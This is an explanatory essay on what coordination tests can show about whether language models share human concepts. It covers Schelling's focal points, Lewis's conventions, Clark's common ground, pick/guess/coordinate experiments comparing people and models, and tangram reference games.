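# What behavioural tests of coordination can and cannot establish about whether a model shares a human concept

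## What is a coordination test, and what is a shared concept?

A coordination test is a task in which a system succeeds only if its choice or interpretation matches that of a partner or group. No answer is correct independently of what the others choose. Economists and psychologists devised such tasks for people, and researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it. If a model agrees with people about where to meet, or about what a word refers to, that might suggest it shares their concept.

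Suppose a researcher tells a person and a model that they must meet in Paris tomorrow. They have made no arrangement and cannot contact each other, and each has to name one place. Both name the Eiffel Tower.

The weakest conclusion is that the model gave the same answer as the person on this occasion, with this partner and this wording. Almost any explanation would fit, including luck or a habit, learned from text, of following "Paris" with "Eiffel Tower".

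A stronger claim is that the model's outputs track the relation between the options, the partner and the partner's community. This means that the outputs change as they should when the relation changes, whatever mechanism produces them. To test this, a researcher could make the partner an old friend with whom the player has coffee every Friday at the same café near the Bastille, or replace the open question with a list of five cafés, four on one street and the fifth on an island in the Seine. A model that still chose the Eiffel Tower for the old friend would have matched the first partner without tracking the relation.

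A stronger claim is that the model's internal representations resemble a person's. An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. A calculator and a child with an abacus can reach the same sum by very different processes, so answers alone are weak evidence for this claim, and a researcher would want measurements from inside the model.

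The strongest claim is that the model understands what a meeting is, what Paris is and what the other player is trying to do. Philosophers disagree about what such understanding would require.

Each of these claims goes beyond the one before it, so one can reasonably accept any of them and reject the next. Most of the argument about coordination tests is about whether evidence for one claim supports the next. Researchers can establish tracking, and not just a match, by varying the partner and the options. To show an internal resemblance as well, they need some way to compare the model's internal states with a person's. To show understanding, they also need a theory of what understanding is.

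### Meeting without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) illustrates the basic problem with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have no plan for getting separated. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on what she thinks he predicts about her, and so on without end. They can solve the problem by going to a place so obvious that each feels sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called this a focal point, which in general is an option that players converge on because it stands out to all of them, though the payoffs do not favour it. Matching another player's choice without communicating is called tacit coordination.

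On Schelling's account, an option must be both prominent and unique to become focal. The lost-and-found counter is no use to the couple if the store has several. On a map with three houses and one crossroads, the crossroads is the better choice even if the houses are more eye-catching, because two players who both settled on "a house" would still have to guess which one. Logic helps players rule out options in this way, but Schelling thought they usually had to use imagination first to find some clue they could reason from. He compared the game to puns and anagrams more than to chess.

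He also insisted that prominence depends on the time, the place and the people. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain may walk to its centre, but only someone who knew mathematics would expect to find a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. In his best-known puzzle, people had to meet somebody in New York City without having agreed where, and a majority of his informal sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), he explained that many of the respondents were students in 1950s New England, where most men attended men's colleges and most women attended women's colleges. Couples met in New York, and the trains ran to Grand Central. When he tried the puzzle on students in later years, they almost never gave that answer.

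So the correct answer in a coordination test depends on the group and the date. This makes it harder to test models, because books can preserve a famous answer long after the people who gave it have gone. If a model chose Grand Central as the place to meet a present-day student because it had learned from discussions of Schelling's puzzle, it would know a good deal about focal points but fail to coordinate with the student.

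### From a meeting to a convention

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), put the problem into the notation of game theory. In the simplest version each player gets 1 if the two meet and 0 if they do not. With three places in Paris, and the person's payoff written first, the table looks like this:

| | Partner goes to Eiffel Tower | Partner goes to Notre-Dame | Partner goes to Gare du Nord |
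|---|---|---|---|
| **Person goes to Eiffel Tower** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Person goes to Notre-Dame** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Person goes to Gare du Nord** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every square in which the players meet is an equilibrium, meaning that neither could have done better by changing only their own choice. The payoffs are the same in all three equilibria, so they give no reason to prefer one. Players who chose at random would meet with probability 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3. With *n* places the probability is 1/*n*, which is close to zero for a whole city. Players who reliably do better than this must be using something that isn't in the table.

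Lewis explains coordination through salience. An option is salient if it is unique in some respect that the players notice, expect each other to notice, and so on. Lewis thought players may tend to pick whatever stands out when they have no better reason for a choice. Or each may expect the other to have that tendency, or expect the other to expect it, and choose accordingly. He thought a mixture of these was likely.

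All of these players make the same choice in a coordination test. Someone with the bare tendency, who gives the partner no thought, will score as well as someone who reasons carefully about the partner's reasoning, provided the same things stand out to both. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a single match which sort of player a model, or a person, resembles.

When a coordination problem recurs, players can rely on precedent. Two people who met at the Eiffel Tower yesterday and need to meet today may both go back there. After enough cases, nobody has to remember any particular one. An American driver who has nearly always seen cars on the right expects the next car to be there too. Lewis called the result a convention. In brief, a convention is a regular way of acting or speaking that people keep to because they expect the others to keep to it. On his first definition, a regularity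 in a population's behaviour in some recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The fuller definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) adds that all this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that some other regularity could have served instead.

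In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, for example, local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. Residents fell into the habit of letting the original caller ring back while the other person waited, though the opposite habit would have worked almost as well.

Language connects coordination with concepts. People speak Welsh because their neighbours do and they want their neighbours to understand them, and the same sounds could have carried other meanings. If that is right, using a word as others do is a way of solving a coordination problem, so it makes sense to look to coordination for evidence of what a speaker means.

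The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Tyler Burge's objection that Lewis had credited speakers with more insight into their own practice than they need. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that convention still governs their speech, although they know of no alternative. It would be unfair to mark a model down for following a usage without knowing that it is arbitrary, since people may do the same. But following a usage then looks like weaker evidence of reflection, in people as well as in models.

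### Common ground

Focal points and conventions both depend on expectations about other people. In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark traced these expectations to common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people think they share.

On the account Clark takes from Lewis, a proposition is common ground for a group when it has a basis that meets three conditions: every member has information that the basis holds, the basis indicates to every member that all the members have that information, and it indicates to every member that the proposition is true. Two people who merely happen to believe the same thing do not meet these conditions. An agreement to meet at the Eiffel Tower at noon is such a basis, because both parties know they made it, and it indicates to each that the other knows this and that both expect to go there. Clark argued that nothing can serve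 as a coordination device unless it provides such a basis, and he applied this to conventions and things that catch the eye as well as explicit agreements.

A rival definition treats common ground as an endless series in which each person knows the proposition, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Clark rejected this as a description of anything in people's heads. According to the entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four levels contain 30 propositions for two people and 340 for a group of four. A model's failure to work through such a series therefore does not count against it, because people do not work through one either.

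Clark divided common ground into personal and communal. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have shared, including their current conversation. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, and Clark counted professions, hobbies, religions and languages as communities, as well as nations. His example is Ann, an ophthalmologist from New Zealand. An American who meets her can assume that she knows the name of New Zealand's prime minister, but not that they both know it. Clark called this outside information, which is what outsiders assume that members of a community know. Inside information, of which there is far more, is what members assume one another to know.

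Word meanings depend on communities in the same way. In Clark's view, nobody can state a word's conventional meaning without saying for whom it is conventional. Shoppers use "fruit" for sweet, fleshy, edible produce. Botanists use it for the ripened ovary of a seed plant, which may not be sweet, fleshy or edible. Two botanists talking over lunch have to settle which vocabulary they are using.

Chatbots fit this scheme badly. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that they have no childhood, home town or degree to draw on, which limits the personal common ground they can establish. It also holds that the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether it can talk about leptons as a colleague would. This argument concerns what people can presume about a chatbot and does not settle how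 well it would perform, since a model may have learned a lot of physics without anybody counting it as a physicist. But a physicist who does not know what to presume may choose differently than they would with a colleague, so a test may have different right answers when people know their partner is a machine.

Researchers use two main kinds of coordination test. In tests of tacit coordination, players each pick from a set of options without communicating, and they succeed if their picks match. In reference games, which often run for many rounds, players exchange words or pictures and succeed if they agree on what those refer to. Strangers in the Paris case have only communal common ground, while partners in a long reference game can also build personal common ground.

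### Three ways to share a concept

*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, which people need to categorise, draw inferences, remember, learn and decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. On this view, a concept refers to something, and a thinker can recombine it with other concepts in deliberate thought. Many theorists make recombination a strict requirement, so that a person who can think that the soup is hot and that the baby is asleep must also be able to think that the baby is hot.

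People also use "concept" for everything that somebody knows or believes about a thing. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the representation a "concept" and the information that goes with it a "conception". The distinction is useful because psychologists have found that people draw on different mixtures of typical features, remembered examples and bits of theory on different occasions. Psychologists had once hoped to find a single body of information, such as a definition, behind each concept.

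"Sharing a concept" can mean any of three things. It can mean having concepts with the same content, where content is what a concept refers to. It can mean having concepts with the same cognitive significance, so that it is immediately obvious that they are about the same thing. Or it can mean having similar conceptions, where a conception is the set of beliefs, examples and associations that a particular thinker attaches to a concept.

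Someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles has a faulty conception of arthritis but, on a widely held view, is still thinking about arthritis. Concepts can also have the same content but differ in cognitive significance. Ancient Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of the planet Venus without realising that they referred to one object. The philosopher Brian Loar described two people watching a man on television who, unknown to them, is also the man they see on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other takes this to be about the man on the train. They have misunderstood each other even though both are thinking of the same man.

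A medical chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. One patient types that she has a headache. The chatbot has never had one, but it may store far more than she knows about causes, warning signs and treatments, so the two conceptions would differ greatly. The content could still be the same. The chatbot's entry for "headache" may refer to what the patient is complaining of, and some philosophers argue that it can do so because the chatbot takes the word from the people who use it. Cognitive significance is a further question, because philosophers define it for one thinker's own concepts. A rough equivalent between speakers is that each takes the other's word at face value, without having to interpret it. If the chatbot treated "headache" and "my head hurts" as unrelated complaints, it would have a problem with cognitive significance even if both entries referred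 to the same pain.

A coordination test does not bear on all three equally. Two visitors to Paris may both refer to the Eiffel Tower while only one of them thinks of it as the place to meet. If they then fail to find each other, it is because their conceptions differ, even though they share the content. Likewise, a match in tacit coordination is evidence of overlap in a narrow part of two conceptions, the part that makes an option stand out. In a reference game, the chatbot and the patient might always agree on which of several descriptions the word "headache" fits, even though only the patient would know what a headache feels like.

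## What does it show when a model picks the same answer as people without talking to them?

*An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) describes one of Schelling's informal experiments, in which 36 of 42 people chose heads over tails when they had to match a partner. They may have worked out what their partner would say, or just said the first word that came to mind. A single match doesn't show which, and the same is true when a language model says heads.

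The economists Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested both ideas by giving subjects different instructions. Some picked an answer to each question, while others tried to match another player. Abitbol reports that the pickers agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, and that those trying to match agreed more often still. So habit produces some agreement, and trying to match adds to it.

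Mehta and colleagues used the term primary salience for the bare tendency Lewis described, and secondary salience for the expectation that others have it. They added a third kind, Schelling salience, for options that players choose by following a rule, such as "choose the odd one out", that would tend to lead them to the same option if both followed it.

### Pick, guess and coordinate

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) reported two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Each had 14 questions with a short list of answers, and people answered under three instructions. Under "pick", they chose any answer they liked. Under "guess", they tried to predict what another participant would choose. Under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same answer as a partner who was also trying to match them. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) later put the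 same questions to models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*.

The options in one Nottingham question were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People's answers varied widely under "pick", but Florida won by a large margin under "guess" and "coordinate". Somebody who likes skiing might pick Colorado for herself but switch to Florida when she has to match a stranger, because she expects most people to prefer the beach. Her switch is evidence that her answer depends on the partner. If everybody had picked Florida from the start, we couldn't tell from their agreement under "coordinate" whether they had thought about the partner at all.

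A model can give the same answer as people when asked to "pick" without considering a partner, so only a change in its answer when asked to "coordinate" is evidence that the answer depends on having a partner to match. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since a player whose own favourite is also the best bet for a match has no reason to switch.

Bardsley and colleagues tested two explanations of how people manage the switch. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players differ in how many steps they think ahead. Some go with their first inclination, others predict that inclination and match it, and others predict what those players will do. Every step starts from what people are inclined to pick, so "guess" and "coordinate" should produce much the same answers. According to the theory of team reasoning, a player asks "what should we do?" and looks for a rule that would bring both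 players to the same option. In the question above, somebody predicting other people's tastes would naturally answer Florida. A team reasoner might prefer Ontario, the only option outside the United States, even if hardly anybody would pick it for themselves.

One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People seem able to reason in both ways, and the task seems to affect which they use. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tested a more conventional rival to team reasoning, in which players assume that their partner chooses at random and pick the best reply. It reports some behaviour of this kind in harder tasks, but describes it as a minor feature of the data.

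There is therefore no single human method for a model to share. A model that changed its answer in the right way could resemble a player who predicts tastes, a player who looks for a rule, or neither.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure in these experiments is the coordination index, which is the probability that two players taken at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* players take part and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

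CI = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten players choose among four options and split 6, 2, 1 and 1. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first player and then a second. In 6 × 5 = 30 of them, both players choose the most popular option, and in 2 × 1 = 2, both choose the runner-up. The other two players match nobody. The index is therefore (30 + 2)/90, or 0.36.

A score of 0.36 would be poor with two options and impressive with twenty. The normalised index corrects for this by multiplying the score by the number of options, which here gives 1.42. Random choice gives an index of about 1, however many options there are, and if all players agree, the index equals the number of options. The ten players therefore matched about 1.4 times as often as they would have by choosing at random.

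Both versions of the index measure agreement only within a group. Suppose that 90% of people say heads and 90% of a model's runs say tails, where a run is one answer from the model. Two people match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and so do two runs of the model. But a person and the model match with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The two groups have identical scores, even though a person would match the model far less often than they would match a coin toss, which has a probability of 0.5.

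### Models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the 28 questions. They ran each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. Their main comparison pools seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public: three from Meta's Llama 3 series, two from Alibaba's Qwen series, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

Under "pick", these models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead shrank under "guess" and "coordinate". They remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

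An appendix gives normalised scores for the larger Llama and Qwen models, with each family taken separately:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Change from pick to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam:** people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | +0.73 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 | +0.22 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 | +0.15 |
| **Nottingham:** people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 | +0.98 |
| Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 | +0.29 |
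| Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 | +0.15 |

The models score higher here than in the mixed pool because models from one family tend to give the same answers. The appendix text says people are ahead on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate" even when the models come from one family, but the table shows Llama ahead on both. It would be unwise to rely on those rankings.

The last column is more informative. People barely agree when they pick for themselves but agree far more when they try to match. The models already agree a good deal without the instruction to match, and adding it makes little difference. Their scores had room to rise, since the maximum for a question with five options is 5.

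Each theory also fits the human scores from one of the two cities. In Amsterdam, people did much better under "coordinate" than under "guess", which suggests they were doing something besides predicting one another's tastes. In Nottingham, the two scores were close, as cognitive hierarchy theory would predict.

I don't think the models' lead under "pick" is strong evidence of skill at coordinating. Ninety runs of one model are more like one person answering 90 times than like 90 people answering once. Someone who loves chocolate would pick it every time, so their answers would match without any attempt to coordinate.

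One Nottingham question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. When people picked for themselves, their tastes varied and their agreement score was 1.46. When they had to coordinate, they overwhelmingly chose money and their score rose to 4.33. The models' score fell slightly, from 2.80 under "pick" to 2.71 under "coordinate", where their most frequent answer was chocolate.

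Aharon and colleagues found no clear gain from raising the setting that controls how much GPT-oss reasons before it answers. At the higher settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in the list. Models often justified this by writing that another language model would probably do the same. But the order of the list varied between runs, so two players who both took the first option could easily end up with different answers.

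Aharon and colleagues also compared the kinds of option that people and models favoured. They had another model, GPT-5.2, sort the answers by whether an option was the only one with some feature, the only one without it, the central one, or the largest or smallest. On the Nottingham questions, people chose most of these kinds of option, while GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central ones. In Amsterdam, people favoured extreme options when told to "pick" or "guess", but shifted to options that lacked some feature the others had when told to "coordinate". The sorting depends on GPT-5.2's judgement of what is central or unique, which people might not share.

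The models sometimes noticed features that few people would. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many of them frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. People in Nottingham mostly chose 2000 when guessing. Two mathematicians might both choose 1979 because a clear rule singles it out, but it is a bad choice for matching most people.

### The culture prompt

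Aharon and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. In one, they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. In another, they listed the four properties and told the model to look for them. Neither change made much difference to the pooled models in Nottingham. In the third, they told the model to answer as somebody from the relevant city, which raised agreement to the human level or above in both cities.

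The culture prompt had a large effect on a question with the options Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models without the prompt mostly split between two answers. With the prompt, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74, which means two runs matched about 95% of the time.

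This looks like a model adjusting to its reference population, the group whose answers it has to match, but the prompt changed several things at once, and any of them could have produced the improvement. In the plain version of "coordinate", the partner was "another LLM". In the culture version, the partner was a human from Nottingham, and the model had to act as someone from Nottingham too and choose by what both of them "would like". The plain version also gave the models a different task from the people's, since the people were matching other people.

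Agreement under "pick" also rose. With the culture prompt, Llama scored 2.48 on the Nottingham questions under "pick" and 2.66 under "coordinate", while Qwen scored 2.47 and 2.31. People in Nottingham gave varied answers when picking for themselves and converged only when they needed to. The models' agreement was about the same whether or not they had anyone to match, which suggests that the prompt gave them a stereotype of local taste more than it got them to think about a partner.

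Local knowledge could even make coordination harder. With the culture prompt and a high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 in the question about years, because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. These are facts about Nottingham, but people there wouldn't necessarily use them to choose the same answer as each other.

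The culture prompt did not help with Florida and Ontario. The prompt that recommended an unusual option raised the models' score there to 2.86 under "coordinate", almost the same as the human 2.88, but the models had settled on Ontario and the people on Florida. The same prompt raised the models' score on the prize question from 2.71 to 3.25, but their favourite answer was "win nothing", while people's was money. As with heads and tails, the models' scores moved closer to people's even though their answers still differed.

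In one analysis, Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B and compared the pool's agreement with that of people alone. On the Nottingham questions under "coordinate", adding the model lowered the normalised index by 0.87 with the plain prompt and by 0.49 with the culture prompt. So although the culture prompt closed the gap in agreement among models, it did not make GPT-oss-120B as good a partner for people as another person would be.

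A rough calculation suggests that, with the plain prompt, GPT-oss-120B and a person matched about as often as chance would predict, or less often. People alone scored 2.18, so the pool with the plain prompt scored about 1.31. If half the answers in the pool came from people, then a quarter of its pairs were two people, a quarter were two runs of the model, and half were mixed. The human pairs contribute 2.18/4, or 0.55. Random choosers would score 1, and a group can hardly agree with itself less than that, so the model pairs contribute at least about 0.25. That leaves at most about 0.51 for the mixed pairs, so they scored no more than about 1.03.

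These detailed results come from open-weight models that are no longer the strongest available. Aharon and colleagues also ran GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on both sets of questions, but they put those results in an appendix. They left these models out of the main comparison because the companies do not expose the full reasoning. Their explanation of why models fail, which relies partly on reading the open-weight models' reasoning, may not apply to newer systems.

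### Playing against recorded people

In a second game, the Bargaining Table, the players' interests partly conflict. Two players sit at different squares on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. With *k* discs there are 2ᵏ ways to agree on all of them, and each is an equilibrium, so the players again need something beyond the payoffs to settle on one.

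Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss's choices with those that university students had made in an earlier experiment. Across the games, two students together earned about 51 points, while a student and GPT-oss together earned about 61, whichever side the model played. With the plain prompt, the student playing orange earned 18.8 on average with the smaller GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with the larger GPT-oss-120B, while the model's own earnings hardly changed. Extra reasoning again made no consistent difference.

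The models did better here than on any of the Nottingham questions, and the result does measure how well their choices fit people's. But a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player did better than the models, earning 66 points when paired with a student on one side of the board and 76 with a student on the other. Anyone who finds that rule can do well here without knowing much about people. The students also chose with a human opponent in mind, and might have played differently against a machine.

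Aharon and colleagues also gave models maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked them to predict where each hiker was found. Prompts about places that would stand out to a hiker reduced the average error by at most 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up somewhere salient, the best prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. GPT-5.5 made that judgement with the hiker's true location marked on the map, so a rescue team could not use it to decide when to trust the prompt. A lost hiker also may not be trying to match anybody, so this task is closer to "guess" than to "coordinate".

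### Shared bias or reasoning about the partner?

In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, five reasoning models from different companies answered 75 short prompts. Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The models did well on prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where they converged on Paris, and worse on more open-ended ones. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible 4.

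A commenter objected that the matching answers showed shared bias, not coordination. The commenter argued that the models had learned similar habits from similar text, so they would give the same answers even without reasoning about each other. The experimenter replied that the models clearly understood the game. In its written reasoning, Claude had described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point", a term that did not appear in the prompt.

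The reply shows that Claude recognised the kind of problem it had, but not that this recognition changed its answer. Someone can explain at length why Paris is the obvious capital to name when they would have named it anyway, and GPT-oss-120B wrote long rationales before choosing the first option in the list. The experimenter agreed that it would be useful to see what the models answered when the instruction didn't mention matching. The experiment cannot settle the argument without this "pick" instruction.

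Another approach is to reverse the payoffs, so that two copies of a model win only by giving different answers. If each copy says heads 90% of the time, they will match 82% of the time and differ only 18% of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would differ half the time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of the same model in several kinds of one-shot games, including games like these. Several open-weight models beat a benchmark from game theory when they needed to match, but the result reversed for open-weight models when they needed to differ, which is what shared bias would produce.

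Matching answers aren't conclusive, because two copies of a model that reasoned identically would also tend to reach the same answer. If the copies needed to give different answers, their best plan might be to choose at random, and a model could understand this and still be bad at randomising.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gave two instances of the same model different roles in a game. If the model had a stable idea of which convention was natural, both instances should have found it. Instead, their performance got worse, although the agents tended to describe whichever convention they had chosen as the uniquely natural one. The abstract attributes the failures of leading models partly to poor reasoning about the partner's behaviour. Shared habits can evidently be fragile enough for a change of role to disturb them.

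On the evidence so far, shared bias is the likeliest explanation for much of the agreement between models, but not for all of it. Llama and Qwen agreed a little more when told to "coordinate" than when told to "pick", and some of the models' written reasoning was about the partner, even where the resulting plan was poor.

A better experiment would start with questions on which a model's own pick differs from the answer people give when they coordinate, such as the question about years, where many models favour 1979 and people favour 2000. The researcher would ask the model the question with no partner, then with a copy of itself as partner, then with a person from Nottingham, and then with a person from somewhere else. The rest of the wording would stay the same, and the researcher would reorder the options each time. The score would be the probability that the model's pick matches an actual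 answer from the partner's group, with the human answers collected from people who knew they were playing with a machine.

A model with a fixed habit would answer 1979 whoever its partner was, while one that adapts to its partner would switch to 2000 for the person from Nottingham and might well return to 1979 for its own copy. It could do this by reasoning step by step about the partner or by having learned which answers go with which kinds of people, and the experiment would not distinguish between the two. Mehta and colleagues had a similar difficulty with people, who could succeed in the "coordinate" condition by predicting others' habits or by following a common rule.

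## Can people and models build a shared way of naming things?

In a reference game, unlike in tacit coordination, the players can send each other descriptions. The best-known version uses tangrams, figures made from a few simple geometric shapes. These figures have no established names, and the same one may look like an ice skater to one person and a dancer to another.

### The tangram game

Two players see the same set of figures. One of them, the director, also sees which figure is the target and describes it, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. In many versions, both then find out whether the choice was correct. After going through the whole set, they start again with the figures in a different order, and they may do this five or six times.

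A director might begin with "someone kneeling, with a diamond for a head and both arms stretched out to the left". If that works, "kneeling with arms out" will probably do next time, and "the kneeler" after that. As human pairs repeat the task, their descriptions usually get shorter, their wording settles down and the matcher makes fewer mistakes. Zhao and Conwell (2025), in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, analysed human games in which accuracy rose from 78% in the first round to 96% in the sixth. Psychologists call an agreement like "the kneeler" a conceptual pact. It is temporary and belongs to two particular partners, whereas a convention in the strict sense belongs to a community. Researchers who study models often use "convention" for both.

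People also do well before they have agreed on anything. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports error rates for the first round of the same games. Matchers who chose from the director's first message alone were wrong 23% of the time, and those who replied to the director were wrong 20% of the time, a difference that was not significant. With twelve figures to choose from, a matcher who guessed would be wrong 92% of the time, so people must already tend to see similar things in the figures.

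### Same-kind and mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pair: two people, two copies of GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. Each pair played 50 turns with one grid of ten vaguely human-shaped figures, and each figure came up once in each of five blocks. The players swapped roles every turn, and the director sent a single description. Nobody told the human players whether their partner was a person. The researchers ran GPT-5 in October 2025 on a low reasoning setting.

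| | Human pairs | Model pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, fifth block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, fifth block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Word overlap with the previous block, at the end | 0.43 | about twice the human figure | 0.30 |
| Analogies | 68% | 5% | 24% |
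| Geometric descriptions | 12% | 38% | 23% |
| Mixtures of the two | 13% | 57% | 52% |

The mixed pairs improved on every measure, but they finished with lower accuracy than the human pairs had at the start. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt.

Despite their identical training, two copies of GPT-5 began far behind people, but they reached 86% in the second block and were almost perfect by the fourth. Jones and colleagues infer that the copies built something during the game. That seems right, since any habits they brought with them would have helped just as much in the first block.

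They may not have built anything much like "the kneeler", though. GPT-5 kept sending long descriptions that repeated most of the wording of its earlier ones. A matcher that can see the whole history can find the earlier message that the new one repeats and choose the figure that was correct that time. It has to recognise the figure when it appears again, but it doesn't have to judge that the description fits.

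The overlap scores also make people look less consistent than they are. Jones and colleagues divided the number of words that two successive descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both. A pair that shortens "leaping dancer with a long arm" to "leaping dancer" has kept the words that matter, but it scores only 2/6, or 0.33. A model that repeats its full description scores close to 1.

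### A prompt for a humanlike style

GPT-5's descriptions were long and mostly lacked the plain analogies that people preferred, so people may just have found them hard to use. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, to be very brief and to get briefer as the game went on. They compared the results with those from the original prompt and from new human pairs.

The prompt changed the style almost completely. Descriptions in the mixed pairs were now about as short as those in human pairs, and 53% were analogies. Participants who played with this version thought it was human 59% of the time, which is no different from guessing. But accuracy was only slightly higher than with the original prompt and still far below that of human pairs, and the overlap in wording did not increase significantly.

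So neither long messages nor a shortage of analogies can explain the whole gap. People's beliefs about their partner cannot fully explain it either. In the first experiment, 83% of people who played with GPT-5 thought it was an AI, which might have led them to make less effort, but the gap remained when most people thought their partner was human.

The humanlike prompt also removed another possible cause of the mixed pairs' difficulty. In the first experiment, players generally kept more of a description's wording if it had worked last time than if it had failed, but GPT-5 did not reliably do this when directing a person. With the humanlike prompt, more of the wording did carry over from successful descriptions than from failed ones, but the mixed pairs still struggled.

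Two copies of GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt achieved high accuracy with short descriptions. Jones and colleagues developed the prompt by adjusting it on games between copies, so this isn't an independent test. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that GPT-5 cannot use brief names at all.

### Different interpretations or weak perception?

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need shared interpretative biases to form conventions, meaning that they must already tend to see similar things in the figures. On this view, two people associate "the ice skater" with the same features of a figure, as do two copies of GPT-5, but a person and GPT-5 associate it with different features.

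This would explain the results, but so would GPT-5 seeing the figures badly. The difference matters for whether the model shares human concepts, because someone who has lost their glasses may fail to pick out the skater while having the same concept of a skater as everybody else.

The first block offers some support for weak perception. If GPT-5 saw the figures clearly and consistently, but differently from people, its copy would see them the same way, and their first descriptions should have worked about as well as people's do. Instead, they worked much less well. The low reasoning setting may also have contributed, but it applied to the mixed pairs too.

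Other models have had more obvious trouble. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that their version of Google's Gemma 3 could not at first produce distinct descriptions for different tangrams. They had to train the part of the model that processes images before they could study conventions.

Zhao and Conwell also ran games between copies of five models, which *TRACE* (2026) lists as GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, two versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model pairs scored between 10% and 30% and improved little over six rounds, although the directors' first descriptions appeared to be largely accurate. If so, the matchers were weaker than the directors, perhaps because they could not connect an accurate description to the right picture. The matchers had the full history and reports of their accuracy, so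 a lack of information does not explain the failure.

Zhao and Conwell looked for structure behind these scores using representational probes, which measure how a set of items is arranged in a representation. In the human games, the representations of different figures became easier to tell apart over the rounds. Because the human data were records of earlier games, the probes can only have measured structure in what people wrote, not in their mental representations. The results do suggest that as people's descriptions get shorter, they also become more distinctive, as good names need to be.

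However, GPT-5 can see some tangrams well enough to identify them. In a pilot for a different version of the game, reported in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 picked the exact target 94% of the time on a high reasoning setting. The pieces came in different colours, so a director could say "lime-green", which would not help with Jones's figures.

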